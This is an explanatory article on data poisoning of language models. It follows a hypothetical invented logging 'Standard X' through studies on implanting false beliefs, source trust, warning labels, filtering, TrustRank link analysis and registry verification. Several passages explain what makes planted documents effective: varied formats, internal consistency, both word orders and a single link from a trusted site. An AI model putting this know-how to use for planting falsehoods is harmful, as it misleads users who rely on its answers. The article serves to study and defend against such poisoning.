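| Everyday language instead of technical language | Weaker on some tests |

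The result for people and institutions is the most surprising. The models absorbed a claim equally well whether it came from a famous university or from nobody in particular, whereas a human reader would trust the university more. This suggests that the inventor of Standard X would gain little by attributing the pages to distinguished engineers.

The effect of technical language is harder to interpret. It appeared mainly in a test that gives the model full accounts of the true and false versions, both in highly technical language, and asks which is more likely. The technical wording may simply have been less familiar to a model that had learned the claim in everyday words. The rewriting also made many documents more generic, so the loss of detail could explain the effect.

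A single author can easily keep many pages consistent, because every page can draw on the same description. Unconnected people who write about a real standard misremember dates, confuse it with an older version and disagree about what it requires. Pages about Standard X could therefore easily contain fewer contradictions than pages about a real standard. In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, consistency made the claim easier to learn, though a careful reader might find it suspicious.

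The researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed how many prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of the same account. The number of prompts hardly affected answers to direct questions, but models trained on more varied documents were much better at applying the fact elsewhere. Paraphrases might therefore be enough to make a chatbot describe Standard X when asked about it, but getting it to use the format in a logging program would take documents that show the standard in use. Documents also worked better than plain explanatory text of the same total length.

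Word order may be part of the explanation. Models that learn "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", a weakness known as the reversal curse. A page that names the format before describing it trains the model to recall the description from the name, but the engineer's question about log timestamps requires recalling the name from the description. A varied set of documents is more likely to contain sentences in both orders.

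### Whether the source matters

Other research suggests that models can learn to trust some sources more than others. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced many of the names with random strings and added "definitions" that linked a string to a person, such as a statement that "xyz" stands for Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two tags, also random strings, which represented two sources.

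The experiment had two stages:

1. The model trained on definitions together with questions and answers about the same strings. Definitions with the first tag always fitted the answers, and definitions with the second tag never did. If "xyz" was Cleopatra according to the reliable tag, the answers described a queen.
2. The model trained on definitions of new strings, without any questions or answers. The researchers then asked it about the people behind these strings.

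The model answered better when the new definition carried the tag that had been reliable before. It had learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well, but it used the ones with the reliable tag more when answering other questions. The effect was small but statistically significant. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones.

In a variation of the experiment, definitions with the reliable tag were true 95% of the time instead of always, and those with the unreliable tag were false 95% of the time. The model relied more on false definitions with the reliable tag than on true definitions with the unreliable one. A model can therefore learn a falsehood from a mostly accurate source more effectively than the truth from a mostly inaccurate one. This might explain why an inventor would want Standard X mentioned on a respected site,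 although the experiment's tags are very different from real websites.

A new website has no track record, but an experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues gives no reason to expect a model to discount its pages for that reason. When they used a tag the model had never seen and asked directly who a string stood for, the model did better than it did with the reliable tag. They couldn't explain this, and the pattern did not hold when they trained the model on everything at once.

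A more serious problem with relying on this effect as a defence is that a model might treat documents as reliable because they confirm one another's claims. The model judged a tag by whether its definitions agreed with other training text, because it had no other way to check them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly warn that widespread falsehoods such as conspiracy theories could poison a model because they seem to have consistent support.

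A medical study found a much larger gap between types of text, though it tested how models respond to text they read rather than text they are trained on. In *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation*, published in The Lancet Digital Health, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to spot false medical claims. (*Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from Mount Sinai, the lead researchers' institution, refers to nine models.) The claims appeared in real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation added by doctors, 140 health myths from public forums, and 300 short cases written by doctors. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that the models accepted the false claim in 46.1% of the discharge notes but only about 8.9% of the Reddit posts.

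Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) attributed the gap between notes and posts to the apparent authority of the source. Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, says in the press release that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. Comparing the notes and posts can't establish this, because they contained different falsehoods. Forum myths, such as using garlic as a rectal remedy, are often notorious, while advice to drink cold milk for a bleeding oesophagus sounds harmless and may never have appeared in a list of debunked claims. The models also rarely accepted false claims in the cases written by doctors, which is hard to explain if medical language alone had misled them.

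In another part of the study, the researchers presented the same claims with different justifications. The models accepted more claims when a sentence stated that an experienced senior clinician had confirmed them. When the sentence stated that many people supported the claim, acceptance fell by almost 20 percentage points on average. This contrasts with Schuster's result. Models seem less likely to accept a claim when it is explicitly described as popular, but more likely to accept it when the same information appears several times. A coordinated set of documents therefore doesn't need to state that Standard X is popular, because the number of pages makes it seem so.

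Model size also seems to matter differently when a model reads false claims than when it is trained on them. In the medical study, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of the false claims on average, while those with over 30 billion usually accepted under 25%. In Slocum and colleagues' training experiments, larger models believed implanted facts at least as strongly as smaller ones. A larger model probably knows more medicine, which helps when it is asked to find an error. It would have no such knowledge about Standard X, and models aren't asked to look for errors during training. The medical study included models as old as GPT-4o, so current models may well accept fewer false claims.

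These findings may be less contradictory than they look. In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, all the documents in a training run had the same sort of credentials, and none argued for the opposite claim, so the model never had to choose between sources. In the experiments by Schuster and Krasheninnikov, it did. Slocum and colleagues also used 40,000 documents, although 10,000 were enough for high belief in most of the plausible facts. With so much repetition, a small advantage from impressive credentials might not show.

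A better test would train a model on two conflicting accounts, one from sources that look reliable and one from sources that don't, with only a few hundred documents for each. If the model favoured the reliable-looking account, the results would be consistent with each other, and credentials would matter mainly when accounts conflict. For Standard X, a respectable source could then make the model more likely to accept the claim that logs must follow it, but would make little difference to the claim that Body B issued it, which nothing contradicts.

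### What a citation adds

The pages in a coordinated set cite one another, which could influence a model even if it learns nothing about the citation network. A citation mentions the standard again, repeats the same details, and may make the claim look supported. Experiments have tested some of these effects much more thoroughly than others.

The simplest effect of citations is to add mentions. If each of 250 pages cites Standard X four times in its reference list, the corpus gains 1,000 more mentions of the name. In the experiments on gibberish, brands and false facts, more planted text generally had more effect. But those experiments varied the number of documents or tokens, so they don't show how the effect of four references on one page compares with that of four separate pages.

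References also keep details consistent, because they usually give the issuer, number and date in a fixed order. Slocum and colleagues found that making documents more consistent with the invented account considerably strengthened the model's belief in it. They revised whole documents rather than reference lists, but the same principle probably applies.

No experiment described here has isolated the effect of a citation. During pretraining, a model only learns to predict a reference as text and cannot open it to check whether it supports the sentence. The model could have learned from scientific papers that sentences with references tend to reappear elsewhere as established facts, and so treat a cited claim differently, but this is speculation. The closest evidence comes from the experiments on credentials, where naming real institutions, invented ones or none made no difference. This suggests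 that citing an impressive source might not add much either. The journal citation of bixonimania can't show whether citations have an effect of their own, because it also added another mention of the name.

A researcher could separate these effects by training two copies of a model on nearly identical sets of documents. One set would cite other documents for each claim, while the other would include the same names, numbers and dates equally often in ordinary sentences without references. Any difference in belief between the two copies would then come from the citations.

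Outside training, citations can help a crawler find the pages. They can also give someone who asks for a source several sources that support one another.

### Documents labelled as false

The papers on bixonimania stated that they were made up. A human reader who noticed this would ignore the rest. To see whether a model in training does the same, Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of every synthetic document. The short version stated that the document was synthetic and that someone had inserted it to make language models believe something false. A longer version summarised the false account and identified which parts were wrong. Another labelled the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

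The warnings weakened belief in egregiously false claims but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones. When the researchers asked the models directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily recognised that they were false. During training, the models either didn't use this ability or used it and absorbed the claims anyway.

A warning may have little effect on the loss because it takes up only a few dozen tokens, and the model still has to predict several hundred tokens of confident text about the false fact. Nothing later in the training material rewards the model for treating that text as false. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, the training data did reward the model for discounting definitions tagged as unreliable, because the answers to related questions contradicted them. A label may need such support from other documents before it changes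 what a model learns. Even the plain words "is" and "is not" had only a partial effect when they replaced the tags in a smaller test without the first stage. The model learned "is" statements better when asked directly who a string stood for, but not when asked about that person's country or other attributes.

One method did prevent belief. The researchers trained a model on conversations in which its instructions gave the false account, identified it as false and told the model to pretend it was true. Once they removed those instructions, the model no longer asserted the falsehood. They suspect that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. The same instruction worked less well at the top of a document, which is the form a web page takes.

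Signs that a text is machine-written don't seem to stop models from learning from it either. The original Llama model rated many of the synthetic documents as highly artificial, often nearly as artificial as documents with an explicit warning, but training on them still changed its beliefs. The researchers also trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about synthetic document finetuning before they implanted the false facts, but this knowledge of the technique made no difference.

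This means that the jokes and disclaimers in the bixonimania papers would probably not have protected a model that trained on enough of them, because an eye condition caused by screens is not an egregious claim. If someone published realistic pages about a fictitious standard as a demonstration, a notice at the top of each would probably not protect a model that trained on enough of them either. An article that exposes a hoax is different because it repeatedly says the claim is false. These experiments didn't test such articles, so they don't show that debunking would fail.

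### Why the answer looks checked

The engineer sees none of this. The chatbot's answer might give the standard's number, publication year, clause on timestamps and issuing body. A correct answer about syslog has the same form, citing RFC 5424, March 2009 and the IETF.

People reasonably take such details as a sign that someone has looked something up. A colleague who has checked the document is much more likely to name a clause than one who hasn't, because few people would know the number otherwise and most would be embarrassed to invent one. A chatbot can produce a clause number just as easily without checking, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the detail should hardly change the engineer's mind.

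Asking the chatbot again doesn't help much, because it is likely to repeat the details it learned from planted pages. A second chatbot may not be independent either. Developers draw on much of the same web data, including Common Crawl, so two models from different companies could have learned about Standard X from the same pages. The engineer could then ask a colleague, who might remember the name from a chatbot's answer the week before, and all three sources would agree even though their information came from the inventor.

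## What filters, link analysis and tests of the model can catch

Developers discard most of the web pages they collect, so they would remove some pages about Standard X without looking for them. To catch the rest, they need a way to distinguish planted pages from genuine ones. The text is unlikely to help much, because a language model can describe a fictitious standard as fluently as a real one. The links between websites are more useful, and tests of the finished model can help once somebody suspects the standard is fictitious.

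### What filters measure

Developers first filter pages with simple rules, such as those on length and repetition, then score the rest with classifiers, small models trained on examples of good and bad text. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) compared ten of these classifiers on three million pages from Common Crawl. He defines "quality" as a page's predicted usefulness for pretraining, which is a proxy for how well the trained model does on benchmarks. Graf and colleagues list resemblance to Wikipedia and educational value as typical classifier criteria. A tidy overview of Standard X resembles an encyclopedia article even if the standard doesn't exist.

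Quality scores can also depend on factors unrelated to quality. The classifier from *DataComp-LM* (2024), an open project for comparing ways to select training data, was trained on English text. In Ostendorff's sample, it gave non-English websites a median score of 0.29 and English ones 0.0005. Such a score is a poor guide to whether Body B has issued a standard.

One of the comments Graf and colleagues tested claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. It passed every filter, with a quality score about 300 times the threshold. Because the filters score whole pages, one absurd comment has little effect on the score, and rewording the comments did not make them significantly more likely to pass.

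Deduplication compares wording, so it removes copies. But it missed the varied documents about Heritage Pie, and in Graf and colleagues' tests it did not change how many planted comments survived. A developer could instead remove pages that have the same meaning. This would remove many pages about Standard X, but also most of the pages that explain RFC 3339, which is a real standard.

A filter can also look for passages that don't fit their surroundings. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, inserted false text into ordinary answers from fine-tuning data and searched for sudden changes in perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. The detector caught 87.2% of the altered answers when they inserted the text at random places, and wrongly flagged 13.6% of the clean ones. It caught only 29.2% of the altered answers when they blended the text in more carefully.

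Even with the better result, the detector would be impractical for a whole corpus. If there were 250 planted pages among 100 million clean ones, it would find about 218 of them but also flag 13.6 million clean pages. A page written entirely about Standard X might not trigger it at all, because it has no join between genuine and planted text. *Phantom Transfer*, another study of poisoned training data, reports that poison can survive defences that inspect or clean the data.

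### Separating comments from the rest of the page

If the text gives nothing away, the developer can consider how it got onto the page. Graf and colleagues propose three ways of doing this:

- **Comment-aware extraction.** The extraction software removes comments before filtering, or the developer filters them separately from the main text.
- **Provenance-aware filtering.** The developer flags pages where anyone can post without an account, or gives them less weight in training.
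- **Temporal consistency checks.** The developer compares copies of a page from successive crawls and treats it as riskier if new user-written text has appeared in between.

They did not test any of these measures. Removing all comments would close the route they studied, but if the software also removed forum threads, the training data could lose engineers' solutions to problems that no manual covers. Giving open pages less weight would be milder, but it would affect an honest answer on an open forum as much as a planted one.

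None of the proposals would do much about the inventor's own websites. These sites have no comments to remove, the inventor can publish on them without open forms, and a new site has no earlier copy for comparison. A developer could compare names as well as pages across crawls, looking for a standard that no site mentioned in one crawl and dozens mentioned in the next. A coordinated set of documents might well produce this pattern, but a genuine new standard would too, so the developer could use the check only to choose which names to investigate.

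Website owners can also make planted comments harder to post by requiring accounts, limiting how often people can post and moderating repetitive text. WordPress runs about 85% of the pages with comments in Graf and colleagues' sample, so a change to its default settings could reach a large part of the web.

### Trust that flows along links

Search engines faced a similar problem two decades ago. Spammers built large groups of pages that linked to one another because PageRank, Google's original ranking method, gives a page a higher score when more pages link to it. In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) proposed a variant in which all trust comes from pages that a person has checked. It relies on the observation that people who make good pages seldom link to bad ones. A page gains nothing from its own outgoing links, since bad pages often link to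 good ones.

TrustRank calculates the scores with this formula:

t = αTt + (1 − α)d

Here t lists every page's trust score, and T is a table that divides each page's score equally among the pages it links to. The list d contains the starting trust. The good pages among those a person has checked, called seeds, share a total of 1, and every other page gets 0. The decay factor α, usually 0.85, weakens trust with each link. The calculation starts with t = d and repeats until the scores settle.

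Suppose a small web has two genuine pages that link to each other and three planted pages that link in a ring. One of the genuine pages lists real standards and is the only seed, so TrustRank gives it the entire starting score. PageRank uses the same formula but divides the starting score equally among all five pages.

| Page | Links to | PageRank | TrustRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of real standards (seed) | Guide to RFC 3339 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
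| Guide to RFC 3339 | List of real standards | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Overview of Standard X | Forum thread | 0.20 | 0 |
| Forum thread | Paper | 0.20 | 0 |
| Paper | Overview of Standard X | 0.20 | 0 |

PageRank cannot separate the two groups. With TrustRank, the planted pages start with zero trust and receive trust only from one another, so their scores stay at zero. Adding more planted pages, or adding links from them to the list of real standards, would not change this.

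A single link from outside does change it. In a larger web, suppose that a trusted page has a score of 0.02 and 50 outgoing links, one of which leads to the overview of Standard X. The link passes on

0.85 × 0.02 ÷ 50 = 0.00034

This trust circulates around the ring and brings the total for the three pages to 0.00034 ÷ (1 − 0.85), or about 0.0023. If the planted pages link only to one another, the total is the same for 3,000 pages as for three. The inventor therefore cannot gain trust by publishing more pages, although more pages would affect a model more in training.

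Whether 0.00034 is a low score depends on the size of the web. Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on 31 million websites. The scores add up to at most 1, so the average was at most about 0.00000003, and a link worth 0.00034 would give a site more than 10,000 times the average score. Their seven-page worked example has the same weakness, since a bad page with one link from a good page scored 0.13, higher than two of the four good pages.

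TrustRank still worked well against spam. One of the researchers examined 1,250 candidate sites and chose 178 as seeds, all run by an identifiable authority such as a university, a government body or a company. The team divided the web into 20 groups by score and checked a sample from each. The five groups with the highest TrustRank scores contained almost no spam, whereas nearly 20% of the usable sites in PageRank's second-highest group were spam.

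Pages about Standard X might attract more links from trusted sites than spam does. An honest company that advertises support for the standard could link to a page describing it. Stoner's Wikipedia paragraph cited his press release, so the press release would have gained trust if Wikipedia had been a seed and its references counted as links. Gyöngyi and colleagues also warn that spammers can post links on unmoderated message boards, which makes a good site appear to recommend a bad one.

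Scoring whole websites creates another gap. In *Hubs or Fringes*, Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026) used links to select training data and gave every document the score of its website. Their examples of the best-connected sites include Facebook, Google, YouTube and LinkedIn. A planted post on a large platform gets the same score as everything else there, as the Medium posts about bixonimania would have. Scoring individual pages would avoid this but take far more computing. Neither method counts a citation that names a document without linking to it.

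### Real communities that look like planted ones

TrustRank gives a score of zero to any page that can't be reached by following links from its trusted seed pages, even if the page is honest. More than 13 million of the sites in Gyöngyi and colleagues' data, over a third, had no incoming links. This was a minor problem for a search engine because these sites already ranked low. But a developer who excluded them from a training corpus would lose all their content.

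Small technical communities are particularly at risk of being flagged by mistake. The sites of a few dozen engineers who maintain equipment that uses an obsolete protocol may constantly cite one another, use the same terms and get hardly any outside links. Gyöngyi and colleagues acknowledge that such a group of sites is hard to distinguish from one that exists to raise its members' rankings.

Badoni and colleagues' results suggest that a developer who filters strictly by trust could lose useful text. They trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on text from well-connected sites, poorly connected sites or both. Compared with a random sample, text from poorly connected sites improved the models' factual knowledge and common sense, while text from well-connected sites improved symbolic reasoning. An equal mixture had the highest average score of these selections over 23 tests, 41.4% compared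 with 39.8% for the random sample. A strict trust filter would probably remove many of the poorly connected sites, although being poorly connected is not the same as having low trust.

A developer could more safely use low trust as a reason to inspect a page closely, which is one of the uses Gyöngyi and colleagues had in mind. Inspecting only the low-trust pages that describe a standard no trusted site mentions would leave far fewer pages to check. The engineers' pages about the obsolete protocol would then stay in the corpus if they passed inspection.

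Developers have made little use of links so far. According to Ostendorff, the closest things to link analysis in production are lists of blocked domains and collections that start from links shared on social networks. The *DataComp-LM* team divided web text into five groups by the PageRank of its sites, and a model trained on any one group did worse than a model trained on a random sample. PageRank did not help Badoni and colleagues either. But these experiments measured average ability and involved no planted text, so they provide little evidence about whether link analysis would catch a coordinated set. CrediBench, a 2025 project, comes closer. It uses a network of 45 million nodes from Common Crawl to predict how credible a source is, though Ostendorff notes that its purpose is not to filter documents.

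Links already influence which pages a crawler visits. Common Crawl relies mainly on harmonic centrality, a measure of how few links it takes to reach a site from the rest of the web, so it is less likely to visit a new site about Standard X. This protection is accidental, and developers have a reason to abandon it. When Ostendorff simulated a crawl of 10% of the pages, following centrality found only 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as visiting sites in random order.

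He recommends fetching about three pages from each site, then fetching more where those pages score well. This works because roughly half the variation in quality scores is between sites, so a few pages give a fair indication of the quality of the rest. In his simulations, the method found up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages per fetch as crawling every site to the same depth. A crawler using this method would probably collect better data, but it might also fetch more pages from a well-written fake site.

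### Testing the finished model

Self-critique and longer reasoning are unlikely to expose Standard X, because the model would check its answer against what it learned from the same pages. Truth probes would probably miss it too, since nothing else the model learned contradicts the claim that Body B issued it.

Poisoning might also make the probes less reliable. The blog post *what happens when you train models on false facts* reports that fine-tuning on false facts made true and false statements harder to separate in a model's activations. That fine-tuning was concentrated, so a few hundred pages scattered through pretraining would probably do less damage.

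Post-training may make the model less likely to treat Standard X as real, just as it weakened brand preferences in larger models, but the developer could not tell whether it had. Ordinary tests of a model's knowledge cover things that exist, so a model could answer every question correctly and still treat Standard X as real.

A developer therefore needs tests that can reveal fictitious standards nobody already suspects. One possibility is to take thousands of engineering tasks, ask a new model which standards apply to each, and put the same questions to an older model. The developer would then check any standard that appears only in the new model's answers. Many would be genuine recent standards, and the comparison would miss Standard X if the older model had learned it too, but there would be far fewer standards to check than in the new model's full set of answers.

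### Tracing an answer to its documents

Anyone with access to a model's training corpus can search it for the source of a suspicious answer. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the training text of the institute's open OLMo models for passages that match parts of an answer word for word. An invented name is well suited to this kind of search because only its inventors have a reason to use it. When the training data is private, only the model's developers can run the search.

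If the search finds hundreds of pages about Standard X, they are the likely source of the model's answer. Finding them doesn't prove that a particular page caused the answer, because the model might have given the same one without that page. To show that the pages as a group were responsible, the developer would have to train a comparable model without them.

Tracing could make matters worse for the engineer, because a list of pages that agree looks like confirmation. A developer can look for signs of a common origin that a reader would rarely check, such as when the pages first appeared in a crawl and whether any outside site links to them. Gyöngyi and colleagues describe a case in which thousands of web addresses with different names all lead to the same machine. However, many legitimate sites share a hosting company, so the number of sites on one server is weak evidence on its own.

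### Repair after discovery

Graf and colleagues warn that repairing a poisoned model may require retraining it from scratch. Few developers would do that for one invented log format. They could more realistically delete the pages before training the next model and look for a way to repair the current one without full retraining.

Deletion is easier for Standard X than for a false claim about a famous company, because the developer can search for the standard's made-up name. Removing every page that mentions it would also remove pages by honest engineers who adopted the standard, but little would be lost. Deciding whether to remove articles that expose the hoax is harder, because a model trained on them might warn the engineer, while a model trained without any mention of the name might treat the standard as real when it retrieves another planted page. Each developer would also have to delete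 the pages from its own training data, since older Common Crawl snapshots would still contain them.

The usual repair for an existing model is corrective training. In Souly and colleagues' test, training on examples of the opposite behaviour almost eliminated the planted switch to German. A developer could likewise train the model on questions about log timestamps paired with correct answers. That might not change the programs, contracts and audit checklists the model writes, so the developer would also have to train and test it on those.

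Synthetic document finetuning might correct the model more broadly, because it implants plausible facts well and "Standard X was a hoax" is plausible as well as true. But it is unclear whether training on a true correction would also make the model worse at distinguishing real things from fictional ones, as training on false facts did.

Mechanistic editing looks less promising because it did badly at implanting facts and because the developer would have to change every detail the model has linked to the standard's name.

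The fastest repair is to leave the model unchanged and either block answers that contain the name or supply a correction whenever a question concerns log timestamps. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, retrieved evidence changed beliefs more than instructions did, so a correction should work better as a search result than as a line in the chatbot's instructions. These measures protect only the operator's own product, and anyone who has downloaded the model would have to add them separately.

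### Models trained on other models' answers

A repair may come too late if someone has already used the model's answers to train another model. Developers often do this because it is cheaper than paying people to write the answers. To test whether poison spreads this way, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on data that was 2% planted text, collected its answers to ordinary prompts and counted how many contained the planted claim.

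One planted claim was that the mathematical constant e is about 3.1415926, which is really the value of π. Depending on the form of the planted text, the attack succeeded in 84% or 100% of direct tests, but the claim appeared in only 1.1% or 0.2% of the answers to ordinary prompts. For slanted opinions and biased recommendations, the share was at most 0.2%. (The researchers' summary puts the rate below 0.1%, which doesn't match all of these detailed figures.)

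They attribute this to how rarely people ask about the planted subjects. In collections with more than four million prompts, at most 0.24% concerned them. The attacker doesn't choose the prompts, so planting more text would not help much. Standard X would probably be rare in a general collection of answers for the same reason. It could be more common in a collection of programming exercises, because many programs write logs.

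The researchers also designed an attack that overcomes this limit by placing the false text in answers to unrelated questions. In some versions, the false value of e appeared in up to 62% of the model's answers, and a biased recommendation in up to 88%. Models trained on those answers became about as poisoned as the original model. The experiments used fine-tuning data, which the inventor of Standard X can't access, so they don't show that web pages could have this effect. Developers would also soon notice if a chatbot mentioned a log format in most of its answers.

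Web pages that a model rewrites for use in pretraining are a bigger concern, because the planted page is part of the prompt, whereas ordinary prompts rarely touch the planted subject. In Graf and colleagues' test, most of the planted brand claims survived such rewriting, but the rewritten text may no longer contain the page's links or address. Unless the developer records which page each text came from, they cannot apply link analysis to it or find it later by searching for the inventor's websites.

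## Checking the claim with the body said to have issued the standard

An engineer who wonders whether Standard X exists can check Body B's registry without having to judge the pages about the standard. If Body B issued it, the registry should list it. This is a form of external verification, which means checking a claim against a record that whoever planted the documents does not control.

Counting sources doesn't verify a standard, because the inventor chooses how many there are. A thousand pages by one author can change what a model learns and what a search returns without corroborating the claim or changing Body B's registry. To get an entry in the registry, the inventor would have to take Standard X through Body B's approval process or break into its systems, and either is much harder than publishing another page.

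### Looking up Standard X

The engineer could make the check by hand, or a developer could build it into a chatbot. It has five steps:

1. Extract the details of the claim: the issuing body, the standard's number, title and date, and what it requires.
2. Find Body B on a list that someone else maintains, and take the address of its website from there. A national standards body, for example, should be on the membership list of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).
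3. Search Body B's registry for the number, then for the title.
4. Compare the record with the claim. The title, date and status should match, and the text of the standard should contain the rule.
5. Decide what to tell the person who asked.

The second step prevents whoever invented the standard from also supplying the evidence for it. A planted page could link to a convincing copy of Body B's website that lists Standard X, so the engineer shouldn't follow the planted page's links.

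The fourth step catches false claims about real standards. Suppose a planted page said that RFC 5424, the syslog document, contains the rule about leaving out the offset from universal time. A search for the number would find a genuine record with the right issuer and date. The engineer would have to open the document to see that the rule isn't there.

The answer should depend on what the search finds:

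| Result | What a chatbot could tell the engineer |
|---|---|
| A record that matches the claim | Body B issued Standard X, and this is its current status |
| A record that differs from the claim | Which details are wrong |
| A real Body B, but no record | Body B doesn't list Standard X, so it probably doesn't exist |
| No independent trace of Body B | Neither the body nor the standard can be confirmed |

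### What the registries list

A missing record means little unless the registry is nearly complete. The RFC Editor's index is nearly ideal for this check because it marks numbers that never became RFCs as "Not Issued". The RFC Editor's *Site Map* also links to a separate list of these numbers. Anyone who looks up a fictitious RFC with a number in the existing range will therefore find either a real RFC with that number or a notice that none was issued.

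ISO publishes a data file, updated daily, that describes everything "currently published or being developed". Anyone may reuse it with attribution, so a developer could load it into a chatbot's software to check names without searching the web. ISO's description of the file doesn't mention withdrawn standards, but its online catalogue includes them. For example, the catalogue still lists a 1976 ISO standard on writing calendar dates in numbers and marks it as withdrawn. According to a library guide from the Spanish university ULPGC, the catalogue includes all of ISO's standards, of which there are more than 25,000. NIST and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, also publish lists of their documents.

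An entry in an index doesn't prove that a document is in force. *What obsoletes what?* (2024), a message to a mailing list about RFCs, reports 1,330 obsolete documents in the RFC index. A participant in *Last Call*, an IETF discussion about reclassifying some of these, pointed out that the index shows at once that a document is obsolete, but anyone who reads only the document's text "will be none the wiser". A language model trained on the text of an old RFC has the same problem. The RFC Editor's *RFC Status Changes* page lists documents whose status has changed since publication.

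Not every entry in the registry is a standard. The *Complete RFC List* includes RFC 9564, the Faster Than Light Speed Protocol, an April Fools' joke dated 1 April 2024 whose status is informational. A program that checked only whether the number existed would accept it as an engineering requirement.

### What a missing record is worth

Bayes' rule, used earlier to weigh up ten pages, also gives the value of an empty search:

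odds after no record = odds before × P(no record | standard exists) ÷ P(no record | standard doesn't exist)

Suppose the engineer has read the pages about Standard X and thinks the odds are 10 to 1 that it exists. If Body B's registry lists 99.5% of its standards, a real one has a 0.5% chance of being absent. A fictitious one is almost certain to be absent, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.005. If Standard X is absent, the odds fall to 10 × 0.005 = 0.05, or 1 to 20, a chance of just under 5%.

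The result depends heavily on how complete the registry is:

| Share of standards the registry lists | Odds after no record, starting from 10 to 1 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 to 1 |
| 90% | 1 to 1 |
| 99% | 1 to 10 |
| 99.5% | 1 to 20 |
| 99.9% | 1 to 100 |

The registries' descriptions of what they include don't give an error rate, so the 99.5% coverage figure is an assumption. It may be too low for ISO, which has about 25,000 standards. If its catalogue left out 0.5% of them, about 125 would be missing, and the people who use those standards would probably have complained.

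Search mistakes may matter more than gaps in the registry. If one search in 20 for a real standard fails because of a mistyped number or a translated title, the chance of finding a listed standard falls to 0.995 × 0.95, or about 94.5%. An empty result then brings the odds only to about 1 to 2. Searching by both number and title takes little effort and finds most of the standards that these mistakes would miss.

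An engineer who started with much higher odds that the standard was real would need more than one empty search to reject it. In the earlier example, ten independent pages raised the odds to 596 to 1, and a missing record would reduce them only to about 3 to 1. But that calculation assumed that the pages did not all come from a single author. An engineer who allowed a 1% chance that they did had odds of about 1.2 to 1 after reading the same pages. A missing record would reduce these to about 1 to 170, so the registry is far more useful to an engineer who is even slightly suspicious of the pages.

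A matching record is even stronger evidence. If a registry lists a nonexistent standard by mistake once in 10,000 cases, finding the entry multiplies the odds that the standard exists by nearly 10,000. Even an engineer who started with odds of 1 to 99 would then put them at about 100 to 1.

Developers could run the same check before training by extracting the names of all the standards in a corpus and looking up those attributed to bodies with good registries. If the registry covered 99.5% of ISO standards, a corpus that mentioned every one of them would produce around 125 false alarms, which a few people could examine in a week or two, whereas the perplexity detector described earlier would have produced millions.

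### A test in medicine

No published experiment appears to have checked a model's answers against a registry of standards. In the closest study, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues poisoned medical models and then tried to catch the resulting errors with an outside record.

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* describes an experiment that replaced part of The Pile, a popular training dataset, with medical misinformation. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens was enough to make a model more likely to repeat medical errors. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, puts the increase in harmful completions at 4.8%. The poisoned models still matched clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those would not have noticed the poisoning. According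 to the supplement to the data-poisoning paper, the model poisoned at the 0.001% rate had 4 billion parameters and trained on 104.7 billion tokens, so the planted text came to about a million tokens, or some 1,700 average-length articles.

For the defence, Alber and colleagues used a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as which drug may treat which disease. Theirs contained 21,706 concepts and 416,302 relationships. The screening worked as follows:

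1. GPT-4 reduced the model's answer to statements with three parts, such as "aspirin / may treat / headache".
2. A second program matched each part to the nearest concept or relationship in the graph, so that "lung cancer" would find "lung carcinoma".
3. If the graph did not contain the combination, the program flagged the passage as potentially harmful. It reversed the result for negative statements, because the graph records mostly what is true and seldom what is false.

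This caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. The combined score, F1, was 85.7%.

These figures overstate how well the screening works. Together with the reported accuracy of 78.1%, they imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the screening flagged more than half of the harmless ones. Flagging every passage would have produced an F1 of about 83%. If a chatbot's answers were mostly correct, this method would raise far more false alarms than true ones.

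Most of the trouble seems to come from turning prose into three-part statements. When the researchers skipped that step and tested relationships taken directly from the graph, using shuffled versions as the false statements, F1 rose to 99.3%. Every true statement in that test was in the graph by design, so the result doesn't measure the effect of gaps in the graph, but it does show that the lookup works. Standard X should be easier to extract than a clinical relationship, because the program only has to find a name, a number and an issuer.

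The experiment also showed that gaps in the record can cause the program to flag harmless passages. The researchers tried replacing their main graph with the Unified Medical Language System, a US National Institutes of Health resource that links medical vocabularies, but it contained only about 11% of the true relationships. The share of harmful passages caught rose to 94.5%, but only because the program flagged nearly everything, including more than 90% of the harmless passages on the same basis. In the calculation above, a registry with 11% coverage would reduce odds of 10 to 1 to 8.9 to 1.

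The researchers also tried more conventional remedies. They instructed a poisoned model to follow evidence-based medicine, gave it relevant abstracts from the medical literature, and fine-tuned another on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced the harmful output. But the models had not been trained to follow instructions or use retrieved text, so commercial chatbots might respond better.

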